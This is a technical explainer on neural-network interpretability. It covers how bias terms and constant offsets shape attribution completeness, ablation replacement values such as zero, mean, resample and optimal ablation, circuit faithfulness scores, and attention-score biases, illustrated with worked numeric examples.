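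The color encoding in B-cos networks supplies another constant. Each pixel has six values: red, green, blue, and one minus each of these. Red and its complement always add up to one, so equal weights on both add the same amount to a weighted sum for any color. This is similar to having a homogeneous coordinate at every pixel, except that an attribution will credit the constant to the pixel. B-cos vision transformers also keep their learned position vectors, so their pixel contributions don't add up to the full score.

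### How much of a prediction the biases carry

For a given image, a ReLU network's output is W·x + b, where W and b combine the weights and biases of all layers along the active units. *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) classified images using W·x alone and b alone.

| Network and dataset | Full network | Input part only | Bias part only |
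|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | 99.2% | 99.3% | 16.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 37.8% | 85.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 18.2% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.1% | 15.8% | 63.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.7% | 5.6% | 58.9% |

The bias part hardly matters on the digits, but in the larger networks it predicts the class far better than the input part does. Li and colleagues conclude that it dominates the prediction there.

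The accumulated bias b varies with the image. Each layer's bias is fixed, but it reaches the output only through the active units, and these depend on the image. A constant b would favor the same class for every image and would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The score of 87.6% shows that the pattern of active units contains a great deal of information about the image.

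The poor results of the input part probably have a less interesting cause. In the larger networks, the offsets come mainly from *batch normalization*, which subtracts a stored average from each unit's pre-activation, divides by a stored standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. The resulting bias is

β − γ · mean / standard deviation

Suppose the example neuron works this way and its weighted inputs, 0.5·x1 + x2, average 5. If γ equals their standard deviation and β is 1, the bias is 1 − 5 = −4. Most of the bias cancels the average of the weighted inputs, so using the weighted inputs alone leaves that average in place. The same would happen with any two large numbers that nearly cancel if only one were kept.

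Grabska-Barwińska's survey of over 20 ImageNet classifiers fits this explanation. Setting all biases to zero ruined the classifiers that use batch normalization. The six that don't use it were barely affected, and only one lost more than 1% in accuracy. In those six, removing the biases mostly scaled all the class scores down by a common factor, which lowers the network's confidence but seldom changes its prediction.

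*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* argues that biases mainly select which units are active. An appendix formalizes this by using the bias to determine which units are active, but passing on only the signal without the bias. Li and colleagues' input part is nearly the same for a whole network, since it keeps the original pattern of active units and drops the offsets. ResNet-50 classifies 5.6% of ImageNet images correctly when it uses only this part, so biases in such a network do more than select units.

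The argument is stronger as a claim about directions, meaning which changes to the image would raise the score. Once the pattern of active units is fixed, the gradient of a ReLU network doesn't contain the biases, so they don't affect these directions. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* focuses on these directions and lists the missing bias contributions among its limitations.

### Whether completeness improves heatmaps

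Grabska-Barwińska used the bias-free ResNet-50 to test whether completeness makes explanations better. For a photograph of a gazelle, the original network gave the correct class a score of 18.3, but in many layers the contributions added up to a negative number. In the bias-free version, the contributions in every layer added up to the class score, 20.2.

She judged heatmaps by removing the parts of an image they marked as least important until the network's prediction changed. The more of the image she could remove, the better the map. She compared each map with maps made for other images, to allow for the damage that any removal causes. Maps that show whether each region counts for or against the class became more accurate in the bias-free network. Maps that show only importance hardly improved, and the best of them didn't improve at all. She concludes that completeness is not essential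 for interpretability.

Her results also suggest that FullGrad succeeds more because it combines several layers than because it accounts for the biases. At every layer of VGG-16, maps made from activations were more accurate than maps made from biases, and adding up the activation maps of just the top three layers beat her version of FullGrad.

A comparison by Ruiz and colleagues supports this. They started from a blurred image, restored the most important pixels first, and tracked the probability of the correct class. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, FullGrad scored 0.53 and integrated gradients 0.30. Across two datasets and two networks, FullGrad beat integrated gradients in three of four such comparisons. But Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer and ignores biases, beat FullGrad in all four.

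Two complete attributions of the same network can differ greatly in quality. In B-cos networks, the networks' own explanations and integrated gradients are both complete. Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the image of that class. For the B-cos ResNet-50, the network's own explanations scored 90.2% and integrated gradients about 57.5%.

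More recent tests had similar results. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* evaluates heatmaps made by ignoring biases and softening the on-off switching of units when passing a score back to the image. Across three image classifiers and five measures, these heatmaps had the best average in 13 of the 15 combinations, and integrated gradients had the best average in none.

But these tests can't detect a missing bias. Removing or restoring pixels in order of importance uses only their ranking. Infidelity, the measure that *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* emphasizes most, compares the change in score that a heatmap predicts with the actual change after altering the image. It first rescales each heatmap by the factor that fits best, and any constant cancels out of a change. The evidence therefore supports ignoring completeness when the aim is to find the important regions of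 an image, but not when reporting that a region contributed 40% of a score. That percentage has no meaning unless the contributions and the starting output add up to the total.

### What normalization does to the arithmetic

All of these comparisons use image classifiers, and *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* describes language models as unexplored territory for its method. The arithmetic changes in language models mainly because of normalization. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a zero vector as the baseline for text, but RMSNorm gives the same result for a vector and for any positive multiple of it. (This ignores a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

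In a model's last step, RMSNorm turns the final residual stream into the vector that determines the logits. Suppose the stream is (10, 2) and a logit equals the first normalized entry, 10/7.21 = 1.39. Halving the stream leaves the logit at 1.39. The contributions from gradient times input add up to the effect of scaling all entries together, so here they must sum to zero, with about 0.05 for the first entry and −0.05 for the second. Integrated gradients from zero has a related problem. The logit jumps to 1.39 immediately after the start of the path and stays there, so a sum over a limited number of steps can miss the whole change.

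A common remedy is to treat the divisor, 7.21, as a fixed number. Böhle and colleagues do this in their explanations, and *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* does the same for LayerNorm. The last step is then linear, and gradient times input assigns 1.39 to the first entry and 0 to the second.

If the first entry is a constant direction with a mean of 10, it now gets credit for the entire logit. If credit is measured from the mean activation (10, 0) with the same divisor, the first entry gets none, and the 1.39 becomes the starting output. Fixing the divisor also hides a small effect of the second entry. The model would produce a logit of 1.41 at the mean activation, so the second entry lowers the logit by about 0.03 by enlarging the divisor.

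## What value replaces an ablated part

An ablation replaces an activation with a baseline value, which every later layer then receives as input, whereas an attribution uses the baseline only for comparison. Researchers use several kinds of replacement value, and a part that looks essential under one can look unimportant under another.

### The replacement values

- *Zero ablation* sets the part's activation to zero.
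- *Mean ablation* sets it to the part's average over a stated set of inputs.
- *Position-mean ablation* uses a separate average for each token position.
- *Resample ablation* uses the part's activation on another input, drawn at random.
- *Optimal ablation* uses whichever constant changes the model's output least on average.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement contains no information about the current input. Two common methods are only partial in this sense. Adding random noise to the activation leaves some of the original in place. *Counterfactual ablation* replaces the activation with one from a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names, so the replacement still contains the information the two prompts share.

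Taking a separate mean at each position can also leave information in place if the prompts differ in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and replacing the activation with the mean removes nothing.

### Each constant becomes a bias

Split a layer's input into the ablated part a and the remaining inputs r, with W_a and W_r for the weights that read them. Replacing a with a constant c turns the pre-activation into

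W_r·r + (b + W_a·c)

The layer loses an input and gets a new bias term, so methods that insert a constant differ only in the bias they leave behind. (If a normalization step comes first, it rescales this new bias at each token.)

Replacing x1 with a value c in the example neuron gives ReLU(x2 − 4 + 0.5c). The bias is −4 under zero ablation and 1 under mean ablation. Resampling x1 gives a different bias for every draw, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

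On the input (11, 2), the neuron normally outputs 3.5. The ablations change this as follows:

| Part removed | Output with zero | Cost | Output with the mean | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Under zero ablation, x1 is the more important input. Under mean ablation, x2 is four times as important as x1. The effect of removing x2 is the same in both cases because its mean is zero. Both rankings are correct, but zero ablation measures everything x1 contributes, including the constant 5 that keeps the neuron on, while mean ablation measures only the contribution from x1's deviation from its mean of 10.

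The meaning of "zero ablation" also depends on the coordinate system. Subtracting x1's mean of 10 and folding that mean into the next bias lets us write the neuron's pre-activation as 0.5·(x1 − 10) + x2 + 1. Setting the centered coordinate, x1 − 10, to zero gives x2 + 1, or 3 on this input. Zero ablation of centered activations is therefore mean ablation of the original ones.

The same ambiguity arises when software moves biases, as TransformerLens can by moving the value biases of attention heads into the output bias. In the earlier example of a head with W_O = 2, a value bias of 3 and an output bias of 1, setting the head's weighted sum to zero leaves a constant of 1, or 7 if the software has already moved the value bias into the output bias. Two scripts could therefore both report a zero ablation of the same head but give different estimates of its importance.

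Some methods for finding circuits use the mean without inserting it into the network. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) splits an activation into a relevant part and an irrelevant part, often the deviation from the mean and the mean itself. The paper compares this with mean ablation, but its method divides each later bias between the two parts in proportion to their sizes. On (11, 2), the deviation contributes 2.5 to the neuron's pre-activation and the mean contributes 5, so the deviation gets a third of the −4 bias and ends up with 1.17. Replacing both inputs with their means would lower the output by 2.5, so the method's contributions are not the effects of a mean ablation. The difference may matter little for ranking, since the method ranked attention heads much as people had in three manually found circuits.

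### When the mean is the best constant

Suppose the rest of the network computes M·a + r, where M is a fixed matrix and r can depend on the input in any way. Replacing a with c changes the output by M(c − a), and the average squared change is

E‖M(a − c)‖² = E‖M(a − μ)‖² + ‖M(μ − c)‖²

The first term doesn't involve c, and the second is zero when c = μ. The mean is therefore the best constant if the part affects the output linearly and the error is squared. Li and Janson give a slightly more general condition, under which M can vary with the input as long as it is independent of a.

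The four inputs used for the regression example, with x1 at 9 or 11 and x2 at 2 or −2, show both cases. Averaged over them, the squared change in the neuron's output is:

| Replacement | Removing x1 | Removing x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.625 | 2.625 |
| Mean | 0.125 | 2.625 |
| Resample | 0.25 | 4.625 |
| Optimal | 0.125 (c = 10) | 2.375 (c = 0.5) |

The best constant to replace x1 with is its mean, because the neuron is on when x2 is 2 and off when x2 is −2, so its sensitivity to x1 doesn't depend on the value of x1. The best constant for x2 is 0.5, which is above its mean of 0, because ReLU removes most of the effect of a low x2.

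Resampling x1 gives exactly twice the expected squared error of replacing it with its mean. This always holds in the linear case, because both the original and the replacement vary. More generally, if the replacement is an average over n randomly drawn inputs, the expected squared error is (1 + 1/n) times the error with the true mean. Resampling is the case n = 1, and the error approaches that of mean ablation as n grows.

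No total ablation can do less damage than replacing the part with the optimal constant. A randomly drawn replacement acts as a constant for the input it is used on, so the expected damage from resampling is an average of the damage done by many constants, which can't be lower than the damage done by the optimal one.

### Optimal ablation in practice

Li and Janson want to measure how well a model could perform without a part, and they distinguish two ways an ablation can hurt performance: *deletion*, which removes information the model needs, and *spoofing*, which inserts misleading information. Suppose a classifier assigns probability 1 to class A on one input and to class B on another, and one part supplies all the evidence. Without that evidence, the sensible prediction is 50% for each class, with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. But if the part's activation comes from the other input,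 the classifier assigns probability 1 to the wrong class, and the loss is infinite.

They measured the effect on GPT-2 small with the *indirect-object task*, in which the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated every attention head and MLP layer in turn and used KL divergence to measure how far the prediction moved from the original. They found the optimal constants by gradient descent, starting from the mean. For mean ablation, they used a separate mean for each position.

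| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median part) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Position mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical part, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the choice of replacement rather than the loss of information. Li and Janson attribute this extra damage to spoofing. In the example neuron, zero-ablating x1 causes extra damage because it leaves the neuron with a bias of −4, when a different replacement value would have given it a bias of 1.

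The choice also affects how well a small circuit seems to explain the model. For circuits of 1,000 *edges* (connections between parts), optimal ablation of everything else gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. An automatic search using optimal ablation found circuits only 29% better than the manually found indirect-object circuit at the same size. With the other replacements, even circuits smaller than the manual one beat it by 84% to 85%. Li and Janson infer that the manual circuit is nearly optimal and that earlier methods made it look worse than it is, but this assumes that its discoverers identified the right parts.

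When optimal ablation removes most of a network, it trains a set of new bias vectors on the task. These vectors contain nothing about the current sentence, but they can contain what all the sentences share, such as that a name comes next. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants may also bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. A low loss therefore shows that the circuit can do the task with suitable biases, but it doesn't show that the circuit does the task in the original model.

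Two further experiments suggest that fitted constants are useful anyway. One examined where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The usual test adds noise to the subject's tokens, then restores some layers' normal activations and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. With noise, restoring five consecutive attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. Replacing the subject with an optimal constant instead showed more clearly which layers matter. Restoring layers 30 to 34 then recovered 42.6%, while windows centered on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise.

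In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the attention outputs at the last token, where the model makes its prediction, with constants in every layer after a chosen point. When the replacement started at about layer 35 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers or later, the predictions changed by less than 0.01 in KL divergence. A bias vector could therefore do nearly everything that the last dozen or so attention layers do at that token.

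### Removing a direction

An ablation can also remove a single direction v, with length one, and leave everything perpendicular to it alone. The usual formula is

x − v(v·x)

This projects x onto the perpendicular directions and sets the amount of v to zero. The alternative projects about the mean:

x − v(v·(x − μ))

Mean ablation of a unit direction v sets the activation's component along v to its average, v·μ, where μ is the mean activation. The result differs from that of zero ablation, which sets the component to 0, by the same vector (v·μ)v on every input, so choosing between the two methods amounts to choosing a bias.

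If v = (0.6, 0.8) and the neuron's input is (11, 2), projection through the origin gives (6.08, −4.56), which puts the pre-activation at −5.52 and turns the neuron off. Projection about the mean gives (9.68, 0.24) and a pre-activation of 1.08. The 6.6 difference between the pre-activations comes entirely from the constant vector (3.6, 4.8), which projection through the origin removes from every input.

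LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and others published in 2023, uses the second kind of map to erase a concept from a model's activations. As Li and Janson describe it, the method makes the transformed activations uncorrelated with the concept while moving them as little as possible, measured by squared distance. The second requirement explains why the map needs a constant term. For a map Px + c, where P is a matrix, the average squared distance from the original activations is

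E‖(P − I)(x − μ)‖² + ‖(P − I)μ + c‖²

Adding a constant c to all activations doesn't change their correlation with any other variable, so c doesn't affect whether the concept is removed. The constant affects only the second term, which is zero when c = μ − Pμ. The best map is therefore μ + P(x − μ). A purely linear map has no constant term, so it changes the average activation unless Pμ = μ. If P removes the neuron's x1 axis, the average squared distance is 101 without the constant and 1 with it.

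The mean is the right constant for keeping activations close to their original values, but not necessarily for preserving what the network does with them. Li and Janson point out that one can instead fit the constant along the removed direction, as in optimal ablation.

### Removing PC1 from a language model

Delisle and Tan applied a projection about the mean directly to the language models, without an SAE. At a middle layer, they set the amount of PC1 at every token to its global mean or to the mean for that token's position. As a control, they removed random directions. The table shows the loss per token, so lower is better.

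| Model | Unedited | PC1 at global mean | PC1 at position mean | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 3.938 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 2.599 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 | 2.759 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | 3.694 | 3.292 | 3.162 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 | 2.969 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 2.585 |

Replacing the ablated part with the global mean damages every model. In Qwen, this makes the typical probability of the correct next token about 350 times smaller. Using the position mean does almost no harm in the first three models but still does considerable harm in Qwen and Pythia-6.9B.

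Ablating to the global mean does so much harm because PC1 mostly reflects massive activations, which only a few tokens have. If 1% of tokens have them, mean ablation gives those tokens about a hundredth of their usual value, nearly the same as zero ablation. Sun, Chen and colleagues set massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to their means without harm because they averaged only over the tokens that had them.

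In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the tokens with massive activations come first in the text, so a position mean restores the right value. This depends on the tokenizer settings. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without its start-of-text marker, the first principal component still explained 91% of the variance after they excluded the first position, compared with 3% with the marker. A position mean would probably do more harm without the marker. In Qwen, massive activations occur at other positions even with the default settings.

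In Qwen, no single constant can be right for both tokens with massive activations and all other tokens. Li and Janson describe an extension of optimal ablation that fits several constants and uses the best one for each input. Fitting two constants for PC1 would test whether Qwen needs only the difference in PC1 between these two groups.

The damage also depends on the layer. Quemy's similar edit to GPT-2 small's final activations did no harm, since no attention layers come after that point and no later computation depends on the attention sinks.

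Delisle and Tan also removed PC1 from the output of one early MLP layer, this time by projection through the origin. Llama's loss rose from 2.600 to 10.910 and Qwen's from 2.579 to 10.111. Restoring the original amount of PC1 at the middle layer barely changed Llama's loss (10.819) and left Qwen's slightly higher (10.381), so most of the damage had already happened in the layers between. This is more evidence that those layers need PC1. The same edit did not harm GPT-2 at either of the two MLP layers tested.

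### How the replacement changes a circuit's score

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. If the circuit still produces the model's behavior, it is *faithful*. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how much the result depends on the details of the ablation.

Their main case was the indirect-object circuit that Kevin Wang and others described in GPT-2 small in 2022. Its score is based on the difference between the logits of the right name and the wrong name:

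score = 100% × (difference with the circuit alone) / (difference with the full model)

The original study reported 87%. It ablated whole parts at specific token positions, using position means over prompts with three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues varied these choices:

- Ablating individual edges gave much higher scores than ablating whole parts. With edges at specific positions, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.
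- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole parts.
- Ablating every token position, instead of only those that the circuit's description leaves out, lowered the scores.
- Averaging over more prompts to compute the mean raised the scores.

The factor (1 + 1/n), where n is the number of examples averaged, would explain both the lower scores for resampling and the higher scores for larger averages. The original study used about seven examples per sentence template, which adds about 14% to the squared error in the linear case.

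An average score near 100% can also hide large errors on individual prompts that cancel out. The middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average.

Much of the disagreement over replacement values has been traced to the constant part of the activations. Mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the chosen prompts and preserve what stays the same. Every indirect-object prompt needs a name as its next word, so activations that represent this fact survive both ablations. The replacement value therefore partly defines the task the circuit is tested on. With mean or resample ablation, the circuit only has to choose between names, but with zero ablation it also has to establish that a name is needed.

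*Tracr* is a tool that compiles a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know exactly how the resulting model works. One such toy model outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An edge from the input to an attention head carries only the token's position, which is the same for every text. Resampling replaces this signal with an identical copy, so the edge looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes the signal and makes the edge look essential.

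Earlier work judged three automatic search methods against the edges needed under zero ablation and concluded that the methods were imperfect, although they used or approximated resampling. Miller and colleagues instead judged them against the edges needed under resampling, and had all three work with edges. Every method then found the correct edges perfectly.

### Averaging or resampling

A part may never take the value zero or its mean value. In the four-input example, x2 is always 2 or −2, but its mean is 0. Replacing x2 with 0 lowers the neuron's average output from 1.5 to 1, while resampling keeps the average at 1.5 because it preserves the distribution of x2. If the rest of a network depends on that average, mean ablation can cause damage even when the particular value of x2 doesn't matter.

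Lawrence Chan and others made a broader case for resampling in 2022, when they introduced *causal scrubbing*, a strict test of circuits. They argued that if a part is irrelevant, any value it normally takes should work equally well. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the objections Chan's group raised to using the mean: it can put the model in a state that never normally occurs, its effect on performance is unpredictable, and it removes variation that the model may depend on.

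Gao and colleagues nevertheless used mean ablation. They trained small transformers on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. They averaged activations over the general training data, so the replacement values don't include information shared by the prompts for a particular task. This makes their test stricter in one respect than the indirect-object test, because the circuit itself has to supply more of that information.

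They accept that mean ablation is a weaker test than full resampling, which was much harder for their circuits to pass. But they argue that unusual states should hurt a circuit's performance far more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a bad circuit look good. To check that they hadn't missed variation that matters, they also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, which severely damaged performance.

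The argument about unusual states works well for a circuit that someone has already chosen, but it is less convincing for one found by an automatic search. The search keeps whichever combination of parts performs well when the rest are at their means, so it is more likely to pick one that does so by a rare accident. Gao and colleagues also fit a scale and a shift to each circuit's final logits. The shift is another constant that the original model didn't contain, and they say it is unclear whether the fitting is justified in general.

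Their strongest argument against the alternatives concerns matched prompts. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name but give the variable different types. Replacing an activation with one from the other prompt therefore preserves the name, so the test doesn't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the text. Mean ablation removes the name because it varies across the dataset, and resampling from the whole dataset would too. The argument therefore applies to paired prompts but not to causal scrubbing.

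### A result that hardly depends on the choice

The replacement value matters less for some conclusions than for others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two automatic methods to extract circuits for six tasks in five language models, then tested whether each circuit was specific to its task. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers mostly weren't. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on the method. For circuits made of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points.

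The main experiments used zero ablation, so a part could look important for every task just because it supplies a constant they all need. One of the heads shared by all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B is an attention sink, which fits this explanation. Mean ablation would keep such a constant in place, so if constants were the explanation, most of the damage should disappear.

Li and Subramani repeated the tests, replacing each ablated part's output with its mean at each position over altered prompts for the task. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy losses under mean and zero ablation had a correlation of 0.97 and were similar in size. With one of the two methods, removing a circuit reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of similar parts did, by 59% of the model's original accuracy under mean ablation and 56% under zero ablation. The shared parts must therefore do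 more than supply constants. For neuron circuits, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80.

This agreement is compatible with the large differences Li and Janson found for single parts. Li and Subramani removed whole sets of parts at once, and in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 shared parts were entire MLP layers. Replacing that many layers with any constants probably ruins the answer, and accuracy doesn't measure how badly. The rerun also kept the original circuits, so it shows that the choice of replacement hardly affects the test of a given circuit. It doesn't show that a search using a different replacement would have found the same circuit.

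## Biases in attention scores and attribution graphs

An ablation can show that an attention head matters without explaining why the head attends to one token rather than another. That depends on the head's attention scores, which in models such as GPT-2 are computed with two bias terms. One has no effect on the model, while the other makes the head favor certain tokens regardless of which token is attending.

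### Four terms in one score

An attention head computes a *query* from the attending token's vector x_q and a *key* from the vector x_k of each token it can see. The score for a pair of tokens is

(W_Q x_q + b_Q) · (W_K x_k + b_K)

and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. (Models also divide every score by the same fixed number, which doesn't matter here.) Multiplying out gives

(W_Q x_q)·(W_K x_k) + (W_Q x_q)·b_K + b_Q·(W_K x_k) + b_Q·b_K

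The two terms containing the key bias, b_K, don't depend on x_k, so for a given query they add the same amount to every key's score. Adding the same amount to every input doesn't change softmax's output, so b_K could be deleted from the head without changing the model's behavior. The query bias still has an effect through b_Q·(W_K x_k), which raises or lowers each key's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the query.

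Suppose a token can attend to three keys. Before biases are added, its query is (2, 0), and the keys are (1, 0) for a word that matches the query, (0, 2) for a name and (0, 0) for a comma. The query bias is b_Q = (0, 1) and the key bias is b_K = (3, 1).

| | Matching word | Name | Comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Query and key bias | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Query bias and key | 0 | 2 | 0 |
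| Both biases | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Attention weight | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Deleting b_K lowers all three scores by 7 and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Deleting b_Q raises the weight of the matching word to 0.79 and lowers that of the name to 0.11. If the query were (0, 0) before adding b_Q, the name would get 0.79, so the head attends to names unless the rest of the query shifts its attention to another word.

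O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, proves that such a score splits in only one way into a part that depends on both tokens, a part for each token alone, and a constant. This split measures both tokens from zero. If we measure the attending token from its mean μ instead, the matrix that links the two tokens stays the same, like the interaction coefficient in a centered regression, but the fixed preference among keys becomes

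(b_Q + W_Q μ) · (W_K x_k)

A head's effective query bias is b_Q + W_Qμ, which reduces to W_Qμ in a head without a bias parameter. LLaMA2-7B has no query bias parameters, but most of its attention still goes to the same one or two sinks, presumably because its queries have a component in common.

*SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the cancellation in softmax to find unneeded parts of a head. It splits the matrix W_QᵀW_K into *modes*, each of which multiplies one direction of the attending token by one direction of the attended token. A mode's importance is its strength times the geometric mean of the token variances along its two directions. If all keys have the same value in a mode, the mode adds the same amount to every score for a given attending token. Softmax cancels that amount, so the head can do without the mode.

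But the importance is also zero if the keys vary and the queries don't, and in that case softmax doesn't cancel the mode's effect. Such a mode acts like a query bias, adding a fixed preference for some keys over others. For example, if the query side is always 10 and the key side ranges from 0 to 1, a mode of strength 1 raises some scores by 10 more than others.

### Why rotary encoding breaks the cancellation

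*Rotary position encoding* (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score then depends on the difference between the two angles, so one can leave the query alone and rotate the key according to its distance. With R for this rotation, the two terms that contain the key bias become

(W_Q x_q)·R b_K and b_Q·R b_K

R differs from key to key, so these terms no longer cancel.

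If R turns a key by 90 degrees for each token of distance, b_K from the example is (3, 1) at the attending token, (−1, 3) one token back and (−3, −1) two tokens back. Its dot products with b_Q at these three positions are 1, 3 and −1. By itself, this term would give the previous token about 7.4 times as much attention as the attending token. The dot products with the query, (2, 0), are 6, −2 and −6, and a different query would favor different distances.

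Real heads rotate different pairs of entries at different speeds, commonly from one radian per token down to about a ten-thousandth of a radian. In the slowest pairs, the angle hardly changes over a few hundred tokens, so the cancellation almost holds there.

A bias that depends only on distance can also be deliberate. O'Desky describes ALiBi, an alternative position encoding that subtracts a fixed penalty from the attention score for each token of distance between the query and the key. The penalty is the same for every text, but it affects attention because it differs between keys.

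Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that with RoPE, removing a constant mode can remove a positional bias. In Llama 2 7B, removing low-importance modes from layers 8 to 11, which their method had marked as redundant, raised perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.58. Doing the same in layers 4 to 7, which it had not marked, raised perplexity to 8.11. The method therefore identified layers where removing these modes does little harm, but the test doesn't show whether the removed modes had constant keys or constant queries.

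### Keeping one interaction matrix

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) traces which earlier parts of a model cause a head to attend to a particular token. Its method, ACC++, relies on the singular vectors of Ω = W_QᵀW_K. Biases and RoPE complicate this because the attention score no longer equals x_q·Ωx_k. An earlier version of the method handled biases with a homogeneous coordinate and RoPE with position-specific matrices.

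ACC++ moves both complications into the token vectors. To replace the query bias, it adds a shift c_q to the token, chosen so that W_Q c_q = b_Q. The pseudoinverse W_Q⁺ gives the shortest such vector:

c_q = W_Q⁺ b_Q

Suppose a head's query is a single number, 0.5·x1 + x2 − 4, the same formula as the example neuron's pre-activation. The shift is then (−1.6, −3.2), which moves the input (11, 2) to (9.4, −1.2). Applying the weights alone to the shifted input gives 4.7 − 1.2 = 3.5, the same query that the original input gives with the bias.

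To replace the rotation R_q of the query, ACC++ multiplies the shifted token by

M_q = W_Q⁺ R_q W_Q

so that applying W_Q afterward produces the rotated query. With a corresponding shift and matrix for the key, the score is

(M_q(x_q + c_q)) · Ω(M_k(x_k + c_k))

and Ω is the same at every position. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, a short companion note, describes the two steps as translating and rotating the token before projecting it.

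The formula is exact if W_Q and W_K have full rank, and reliable in practice if they are also well-conditioned. In GPT-2 small (which has biases), Gemma-2 2B (which has RoPE), and Pythia-160M (which has both), Franco and colleagues found that all condition numbers were below 1,000 and most were far lower.

Other shifts, such as (−8, 0) in the example, can also replace the −4. This one differs from the shortest shift only in a direction that W_Q maps to zero, so using it changes neither the singular vectors nor the shift's component along them. With a homogeneous coordinate, by contrast, the singular vectors depend on the size of the constant.

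There is also some evidence that a single matrix is informative under RoPE. In a preliminary experiment, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that the singular vectors of the matrix for distance zero still aligned with features that don't depend on position.

The biases are still part of the calculation, however. ACC++ divides a token's vector into the outputs of earlier layers and looks for a small set whose removal would stop the head from attending to the chosen token. For simplicity, Franco and colleagues describe this search for a head without biases or RoPE. A query bias adds one more contribution, the shift c_q. If the search never removes c_q, it can't identify the query bias as the reason the head attends to that token.

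ACC++ treats the key bias correctly in models without RoPE because it measures effects on the attention weight after softmax. Adding 6 to every key's score, for example, doesn't change that weight, so ACC++ counts it as having no effect. The earlier version used a linear substitute for the attention weight, and its circuits for the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B averaged 7,086 edges, compared with 215 for ACC++. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the better treatment of softmax may explain only part of this reduction.

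### A bias listed beside the features

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) explain attention scores with SAE features. They write the residual stream at each token as a sum of active features, a bias and an error. Substituting this sum for both the query token and the key token turns the score into a sum of products, which they call *QK attributions*. One product might pair two features, and another the query token's bias with a feature of the key token. If the normalization step has an offset, it becomes part of the bias.

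The query-side bias appears in two of Kamath and colleagues' examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model reads a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends on a later "Aunt Mary", and it correctly continues with "Sue". In the heads involved, query-side features for "Mary" interact with key-side features for the token after "Mary". The query-side bias also interacts with general name features, which they take as a sign that these heads tend to attend to names.

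In the second example, the model has to choose which of three options is the year World War II ended. The heads that attend to the right option respond to a "correct answer" feature on its tokens. Part of this response comes from query features related to multiple-choice questions, and part from the query-side bias. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the heads have "an overall inclination" to attend to correct answers, which becomes stronger when the context calls for a correct answer.

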